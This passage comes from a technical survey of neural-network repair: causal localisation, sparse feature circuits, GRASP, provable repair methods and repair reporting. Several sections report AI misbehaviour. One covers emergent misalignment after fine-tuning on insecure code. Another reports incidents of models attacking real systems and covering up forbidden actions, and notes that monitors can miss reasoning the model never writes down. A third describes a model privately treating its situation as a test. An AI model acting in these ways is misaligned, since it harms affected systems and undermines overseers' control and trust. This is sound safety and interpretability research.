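score(u) = E(effect of removing u after removing S) − E(effect of removing u from the intact model)

Here E is the average squared change in the model's next-word scores, with more weight on words to which the intact model assigns high probability. A head scores zero if removing it always has the same effect, or never has any, while a backup scores high. In the two-detector example, if S contains only a, removing b has no effect while a is working but changes the output by 1 once a is removed, so b scores 1.

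Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on the intact model can always find backup components. They construct a backup and an irrelevant component with the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone, so any such score must rank them equally.

On GPT-2 small, the method ranked the eight known backups among 141 candidates with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model alone. A gradient-based version reached 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from testing the model both intact and with heads removed. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave an AUC of only 0.40, so the method is unlikely to be merely detecting heads that react to any damage.

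They also checked that the selected heads were responsible for the repair. After removing the main heads, they held the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs to stop them compensating. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

The evidence beyond this one circuit is weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.123. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a partial account of the mechanism made it more complete than adding random heads did. In five of the eight models, the selected heads also did better than heads already known to do the same kind of work.

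The method also needs someone to supply the main set S, and it can miss backups that cover for each other. Suppose any one of three detectors, a, b and c, is enough to produce the output. After an engineer removes a, removing either b or c alone has no effect because the other still works. Both backups therefore score zero unless S already contains one of them.

Localisation on an intact model therefore identifies the components that matter before a repair, but the repair may bring others into use. CARE, for example, scores the neurons once, before changing the highest-ranked ones. An engineer who disables components in a language model should repeat the localisation on the changed model, even if the first measurement was accurate. Gong and colleagues did not repair any weights, so their experiments don't show how often backups defeat a repair in practice.

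### Letting a person choose what to remove

A list of responsible heads or neurons doesn't show whether they do something wrong. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, look for causes in units that a person can interpret. They train a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations x as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

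Each v is a direction in the activations, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which is usually zero. The constant b is the same for every text. The error is whatever the dictionary does not capture, between 1% and 15% of the variance in the model Pythia-70M.

Sparse Feature Circuits measures each feature's indirect effect by setting it to zero, or to its value on another text, and recording how the output changes. Doing this separately for every feature would take too long, so the paper estimates the effects with a form of Integrated Gradients, using ten points between the feature's original and replacement values. Estimates from a single gradient were accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers. The features with the largest effects form a small network called a circuit. For choosing between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 features and error terms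 explained most of the model's performance. About 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it, although the comparison favours the features because each error term can contain a lot of information.

The procedure for repair, SHIFT, uses such a circuit to remove a shortcut:

1. Find the features that most affect a classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
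3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data.

Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that reads biographies and decides whether someone is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Methods such as DFR could not have helped, because there were no female professors or male nurses with which to build balanced groups. The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

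The table gives results on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender instead of the profession, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
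| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the repaired classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. Retraining on the biased data was safe because the classifier could no longer use the main features that would have let it detect gender.

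The fifth row is the most informative comparison. For it, the researchers used balanced labels to find the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy, and removed them without checking whether they made sense. Choosing features by human judgement, without those labels, did as well on average and much better for the worst group. The researchers could not use human judgement to choose neurons, because almost none were interpretable.

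SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance, but the researchers knew they had planted gender in the data. The test therefore doesn't show how well people would recognise a shortcut they did not expect. It also used just two professions and a very small model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) rebuilt the same circuit with an autoencoder fine-tuned for a narrower subject, and the circuit still included error terms that nobody could interpret.

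### Reading a shortcut from the change in the weights

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower dataset, can introduce a shortcut into a model. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it became misaligned on unrelated subjects, giving harmful answers to questions about ethics or history. This did not happen when they presented the same code as teaching material.

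*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a causal graph in which the intent behind the dataset is a confounder. That intent determines both the task T (writing insecure code) and a persona S (a malicious programmer who hides the flaws). Every example contains both, so the model learns the persona along with the task and adopts it in other conversations.

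Their method, GRASP, looks for the persona in the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, ΔW, and needs no labels. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. In each matrix of weight changes, find the strongest single pattern, u₁v₁ᵀ. Here v₁ is the input direction to which the change responds most, and u₁ is the output direction in which it pushes.
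3. Discard the fine-tuned weights, return to the original model and fine-tune it again. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along that pattern: g ← g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩u₁v₁ᵀ.

The method uses the changes that fine-tuning made at every site, so it doesn't need tracing to choose a layer. It also preserves anything the original model already represented along those directions, which SHIFT would set to zero. The aim is to keep the concept while preventing the model from learning a new reliance on the persona.

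Finding the right pattern depends on three assumptions:

- The persona pulls the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength varies.
- The task is complex, so its pull is spread fairly evenly over r separate directions.
- The link between persona and task is surprising to the original model, so the persona's average pull, α, is much stronger than the task's, μ.

If the persona's true directions are u and v, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

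|u₁ · u| × |v₁ · v| ≥ 1 − 2μ / (α√r) − noise,

where the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. A value of 1 would mean that the method found the directions exactly. If the task's pull is a fifth as strong as the persona's and is spread over 16 directions, the agreement is at least 0.9, ignoring noise. If the two pulls are equally strong and the task has only four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

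According to a second theorem, with enough data, the projection removes all of the persona's contribution and at most about 1/√r of the task's, where r is the number of directions. With 16 directions, the task could still lose about a quarter of its contribution.

The reported losses were much smaller. On a coding model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance gained on the insecure-code task. With GRASP, a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice was about one-fifth as misaligned as after ordinary fine-tuning, and it kept its performance on the task. In the third experiment, fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users shifted a model's politics on unrelated topics. GRASP more than halved the shift and improved the model's financial advice.

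Those experiments used datasets with a strong, known slant, where the third assumption is most plausible. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider it an advantage that the bound becomes empty when the correlation is natural. But the algorithm will still block the strongest pattern it finds in that case, even if the pattern is part of the task. The researchers suggest inspecting the pattern first and using knowledge of the subject to judge whether it is spurious, so the method, like SHIFT, relies on someone's causal judgement about the world.

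GRASP is also less of a repair than ROME or SHIFT, because it discards the flawed fine-tuned weights and repeats the training. This requires the original weights and the training data, so an engineer who has only the finished model can't use it.

### How complete an account is possible?

None of these methods requires a full explanation of the model. With one, an engineer could look for backup components before they became active, and would not have to override a fact in the wrong layer. But a full explanation has proved difficult to produce. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued one for years by breaking networks into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had substantially shifted its priorities towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

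Lindsey gives other reasons besides difficulty. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. The company has also had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Finding the root cause of one such incident is a smaller task than explaining the whole model, and is closer to what is needed to repair a model. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse engineering.

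Tools that translate activations into text have made faster progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful explanation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings by other methods. A description can suggest a possible cause of a behaviour, but engineers still need an intervention to confirm it. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

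In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for the working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata argues that quirks of one old image network misled earlier researchers. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% did after later improvements to the architecture. If the hypothesis is right, a person could apply SHIFT's test of relevance directly to neurons, without an autoencoder and the errors it introduces, though engineers would still have to test neurons in combination to find backups.

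## How far can a repair be verified?

An engineer who says a repair worked might mean that the defect is now rare among tested inputs, that a stated property holds on every input in a stated region, or that the network no longer relies on the spurious feature. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and none implies the next.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose that a repaired network breaks a rule on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. If an engineer tests n independent inputs of the same kind, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

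(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With no violations in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.0003. At that rate, a network used a million times a day would break the rule 300 times a day.

One of the aircraft networks that CARE repaired had no violations on 10,000 sampled inputs. This result puts the true violation rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only if those inputs played no part in the repair, and CARE's search chose weights by their violation rate on sampled inputs. Suppose the search tries 2,000 sets of weights (20 particles for 100 rounds), each of which breaks the rule on 0.06% of inputs. Each set has only a 0.25% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, but if their violations are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. The engineer would then report a limit of 0.03%, which is half the true rate. Testing the final network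 on fresh inputs avoids this error.

The limit also assumes that each kind of input is as common in use as in the test. If every kind is at most k times as common in use, the limit rises to 3k/n. Suppose a repaired chest-scan network fails only on scans with a black border, which make up 1 in 100,000 scans at hospitals A and B. A test of 10,000 scans from those hospitals would probably include none of them. At a hospital where 1 scan in 10 has a border, k is 10,000 and the limit is 3, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

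Random sampling can miss violations that a directed search finds. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) used CARE to repair a credit network that treated some men and women differently. Among 100,000 random inputs, the share for which changing the gender changed the network's answer fell from 7.43% to 2.46%. But of four tools that search for such cases, two found slightly more than before the repair and two found fewer.

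### Turning repair into a linear problem

Provable repair changes a network so that a stated property is certain to hold on a stated set of inputs. PRDNN, the method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), uses linear programming to find the smallest change that satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

Suppose a single neuron outputs max(0, 2x − 1), where x is the brightness of a hospital's token, from 0 to 1. The output must never exceed 0.6, but it currently reaches 1.

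The weight of 2 determines how steeply the output rises and, together with the −1, where the neuron switches on (at x = 0.5). Changing the weight changes both, so the output is not a linear function of the weight. In a full network, changing one layer can also switch later neurons on or off, and repairing even a single layer is then NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

PRDNN separates the two effects by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The second calculates the output, with each neuron on or off as in the first copy, and the engineer changes weights only there. If the weight changes by Δ, the neuron's output is (2 + Δ)x − 1 when x is above 0.5 and zero otherwise. Between 0.5 and 1 this is a straight line, so its highest value is at one end. Two inequalities therefore cover infinitely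 many inputs:

- at x = 0.5: 0.5Δ ≤ 0.6
- at x = 1: 1 + Δ ≤ 0.6

The smallest change that satisfies both is Δ = −0.4, which makes the weight 1.6.

The same reasoning works for a whole layer. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, every later layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the output is linear in the changes to one layer's weights. Changing two layers at once would break this linearity, because the unknown changes would be multiplied by each other. The linear programme either finds the smallest repair or proves that no repair of this kind exists in that layer.

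Just above x = 0.5, the repaired neuron's output jumps from 0 to −0.2, a value that no ordinary ReLU neuron can produce. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) lists this loss of continuity among PRDNN's weaknesses.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested PRDNN on SqueezeNet, an image network with 727,626 parameters, which they had cut down to nine classes. The network classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult ones. In seven of the ten layers they tried, PRDNN found a repair that corrected all the difficult images. It proved that no such repair existed in two others and ran out of time on one. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 points, compared with 13 to 15 points for further training on the difficult images. But they chose the best layer using the same 500 or so ordinary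 images they used to measure this drop, so 5.3 points is a somewhat optimistic estimate.

Neurons usually switch on or off at many points within a region of inputs. PRDNN divides the region into pieces on which the network is linear, then checks the corners of each piece. In one test, Sotoudeh and Thakur required a network to read a digit correctly at every point on the line between a clear image and a foggy copy. One hundred such lines had 16,024 corners, and repairing the last layer took 18 seconds. Accuracy on a separate set of foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, so the guarantee for the 100 lines did not extend to all foggy digits.

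### One network instead of two, or a patch

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the second copy. Their tool, APRNN, requires every neuron to stay on one side of its switching point throughout the region. For the single neuron, with weight w and bias b, the constraints between x = 0.5 and x = 1 are:

- the neuron stays on: 0.5w + b ≥ 0 and w + b ≥ 0
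- the output obeys the rule: 0.5w + b ≤ 0.6 and w + b ≤ 0.6

Starting from w = 2 and b = −1, the smallest total change these constraints allow gives w = 1.2 and b = −0.6. The output then rises smoothly from 0 to 0.6, but the total change is 1.2, three times PRDNN's. The ordinary neuron max(0, 1.6x − 1) also obeys the rule and needs a smaller change, but the constraints exclude it because it switches on inside the region, at x = 0.625. APRNN can therefore miss a repair that exists.

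Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, keeps the existing weights and adds a patch, a small extra network that corrects the output on one faulty linear piece and fades out quickly beyond its edges. Fu and Li prove that the patch does not affect pieces that don't touch the faulty one and, if it fades steeply enough, does not break a correct neighbouring piece. In one experiment, they repaired 100 misclassified test digits, and test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. That gain is 100 images in 10,000, so REASSURE apparently corrected almost no images beyond the 100 it was given.

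Tao and colleagues found the same when they used each method to repair a small network on 100 foggy digits:

| Method | Accuracy lost on clear digits (points) | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 1.3 | 31.5 | 5 seconds |
| PRDNN | 2.1 | 23.3 | 187 seconds |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 seconds |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 second |

The lookup table stores the right answers for the 100 images and overrides the network when one of them appears. It meets the same guarantee as the other three, so a guarantee for a finite list is worth little unless the repair also works on similar inputs.

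Tao and colleagues also report that REASSURE can return a wrong network, without warning, when two inputs on the same linear piece need conflicting corrections. This contradicts the claim of soundness in Fu and Li's title, at least for repairs of several inputs.

### What the guarantees cost

The next table compares the networks and guarantees in these experiments. HCAS is a simplified version of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system.

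| Method | Network (parameters) | Guarantee covers | Time | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | VGG19 (143.7 million) | 50 listed images | 61 minutes | 0.7 points of accuracy |
| PRDNN | SqueezeNet (727,626) | 752 listed images | 8.5 minutes | 5.3 points of accuracy |
| PRDNN | ACAS Xu (13,350) | One safety rule on ten flat slices of the input space | 21 seconds | None of 5,466 right answers broken |
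| APRNN | ACAS Xu (13,350) | Five safety rules on all valid inputs | 102 seconds | No figure given |
| REASSURE | HCAS (about 3,000) | 87 linear pieces | 2.5 seconds | 0.1 points of accuracy |

The large networks have guarantees only for listed images, as do the transformers in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur). The guarantee for all valid inputs was possible for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. APRNN's calculation must include every corner of a region, and a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. For a small digit network, Tao and colleagues reached 16 dimensions, or 65,536 corners, in 3.7 hours. A box that lets all 784 pixels of a digit image vary has about 10²³⁶ corners.

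REASSURE avoids listing corners but makes the network bigger. After 500 patches, one network grew from 150,210 to 318 million parameters, and classifying one image took a minute.

A guarantee for one region does not apply outside it. In another repair of the same ACAS Xu network, Tao and colleagues' guarantee covered only 24 small boxes. The repair also corrected all 169,625 violations they tested outside the boxes, but the repaired network broke a safety rule at 0.6% of 284 million points that had been safe.

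### Fairness and controllers

Fairness suits provable repair because the relevant region is easy to describe. PROF, which Ma and colleagues published in May 2026, takes 100 people from the training data and considers every version of each person with a different gender, race or age. It guarantees that all versions of the same person get the same answer:

1. For each activation just before the last layer, calculate an interval that covers all versions of a person. Train the earlier layers to narrow these intervals.
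2. Find the smallest change to the last layer that puts each person's whole range of outputs on one side of the threshold between yes and no.

Intervals alone give bounds that are too loose because they ignore how activations depend on each other. Suppose two activations are 2 + g and 3 − g, where g is 0 or 1. Each lies between 2 and 3, so adding their intervals gives a range of 4 to 6, although the sum is always 5. For the second step, PROF therefore uses bounds written as formulas in the inputs, which preserve these dependencies.

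Ma and colleagues tested PROF on nine combinations of dataset and protected feature. Among the 100 people in the repair set, the average share who received inconsistent answers fell from 9.2% to zero, as guaranteed. In the full datasets, where the guarantee does not apply, it fell from 10.6% to 0.4% with PROF and to 4.5% with CARE. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points with PROF and 2.4 with CARE. PROF took 18 seconds on average and CARE took 244.

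A network can be consistent without being useful. About 70% of the applicants in the German credit data are good risks. After PROF's repairs for gender and for age, the networks were right 69.67% of the time and showed no discrimination. A network that approved everybody would be expected to do about the same.

Controllers are harder to repair because an accident may happen several steps after the decision that caused it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this delay for controllers that divide all possible states into cells and choose one action per cell. Step by step, its repair procedure, ReachECO, calculates boxes that contain every state the system could reach.

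Suppose one of these boxes contains cars 10 metres from a barrier, and the controller's action there leads to a collision. ReachECO looks for a safe action to replace it. If there is none, it goes back a step, to 30 metres, and looks for an action that leaves a safe choice at 10 metres. It then changes the actions in the affected cells and repeats the check from the earliest step the change could influence.

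The guarantee covers every path from a stated set of starting positions, either for a fixed number of steps or indefinitely if the set of reachable states stops growing. It holds only if the model of the car's motion includes everything the real car could do. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that an exhaustive version finds a repair whenever one exists within its approximation. They repaired unsafe controllers on three benchmarks. These controllers run as exact logic circuits, which are easier to check and patch than ordinary networks.

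### Ignoring a column and ignoring a background

Ma and colleagues can state exactly what it means to ignore gender because gender is a column in their data. For a network that classifies birds, the equivalent statement would be

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in B(x),

where B(x) contains every version of image x with a different background and the same label. A proof needs a description of this set, and the pixels don't supply one. Replacing everything outside the bird's outline is not enough, because water also hides the bird's legs and reflects light onto its feathers. If B(x) contains only plain grey backgrounds, a network could pass the test and still respond to water. If it contains images in which the new background covers the beak, a good network could fail.

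The hospital's token is an easier case. An engineer could allow every pixel in one corner to take any value and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same. A proof would show that the answer doesn't depend on that corner, but it could still depend on the hospital, because most regions of the real X-rays reveal which hospital they came from.

An image generator could stand in for B(x). A proof covering all the generator's settings would then apply to every background it can produce, but not to any others.

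In practice, engineers test reliance by intervening on a sample of images, and the result depends on the quality of the edits. Let r be the share of scans for which a perfect removal of the token would change the answer, c the share for which the actual edits change it, and e the share of faulty edits. Faulty edits can create changes, for example by damaging the lung shadow, or hide them by leaving traces of the token. Therefore

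c − e ≤ r ≤ c + e.

Suppose that 10,000 edits change no answers, but 3% of the edits are faulty. The sampling limit on c is 0.03%, but r could still be as high as about 3%. Testing more scans would not lower the 3%. UNMASK's edits on its main task had an error rate above 3%.

A control can show how much of an effect comes from the editing itself. For example, the engineer could erase each token, redraw it in the same place and count how many answers change. A real intervention avoids digital editing. If technicians placed tokens on randomly chosen patients for a week, the difference between the network's average outputs with and without tokens would estimate the token's average causal effect. This estimate would include any effect that digital edits fail to reproduce, but it would not reveal changes in individual answers that cancel out.

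### Combining causal localisation with a proof

PRDNN and APRNN both leave the engineer to choose which layers to change. For the 752 difficult images, trying all ten layers of SqueezeNet in turn took more than four hours. Causal localisation could shorten the search by suggesting a layer, or a few neurons within it. Changing fewer weights would also make the linear programme smaller, which matters for large networks, since PRDNN ran out of memory on VGG19.

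The guarantee would hold even if the causal scores were wrong. If they pointed to the wrong neurons, the linear programme would either still find a valid repair or prove that none exists among those weights. Localisation would affect only how long the repair took and what side effects it had. Hase and colleagues' results give reason for caution about localisation, because in language models the places where tracing found a fact barely predicted where editing it would work.

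PRDNN, APRNN, REASSURE and PROF do not use causal scores to choose which weights to change. Of the methods described here, those that come closest to combining causal analysis with proven repair are for controllers. Lu and colleagues search for an actual cause and also obtain a proven repair, but Kresse and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only to the failure analysed. ReachECO also searches backward for an earlier decision that would have prevented the accident, and its guarantee covers every path from the starting region.

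A useful experiment would run PRDNN on the neurons that CARE selects, on an equal number of random neurons, and on the whole layer, then compare how long each repair takes and what side effects it has. All three repairs would meet the same guarantee, so the comparison would show what localisation adds.

### What a repair report should contain

You and colleagues' tests of 16 methods found that repairs often damage answers that were right before. A report that gives only the fall in the defect is therefore incomplete. It should also include:

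- **The rule and its scope.** Which inputs does the rule cover, and who decided that the feature is spurious there?
- **Held-out data.** The report should give the number of violations on inputs that played no part in choosing neurons, settings or weights, with a confidence limit for each group. Even with no errors among 80 scans, the limit is nearly 4%.
- **Side effects.** These include accuracy in every group and any change in fairness or in resistance to attack.
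- **Negative flips.** Corrections and new errors should appear separately. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) does this for controllers by counting "introduced bugs", test samples that were safe before the repair and faulty after it.
- **Interventions.** The effect of changing the spurious feature needs an estimate of how many edits were faulty.
- **A changed distribution.** At least one test set should come from a place where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
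- **Any proof.** The report should state the exact region, the property and the assumptions.

Suppose an engineer repairs the token-reading network so that it reads only the lungs. The test data are 3,200 new scans from hospitals A and B, in the same proportions as before, and 200 from a hospital where half the patients have pneumonia and technicians place tokens at random. The expected results are:

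| | Hospitals A and B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before repair | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy after repair | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 144 of 160 | 90 of 100 |
| Right answers broken | 304 of 3,040 | 10 of 100 |
| Negative flip rate | 9.5% | 5% |

At A and B, the repaired network corrects 144 errors but makes 304 new ones, a net loss of 160 right answers. All the new errors are on scans where the token matched the diagnosis and the lungs were misleading. Doctors at those hospitals would need to know this before switching networks, because the errors now fall on different patients.
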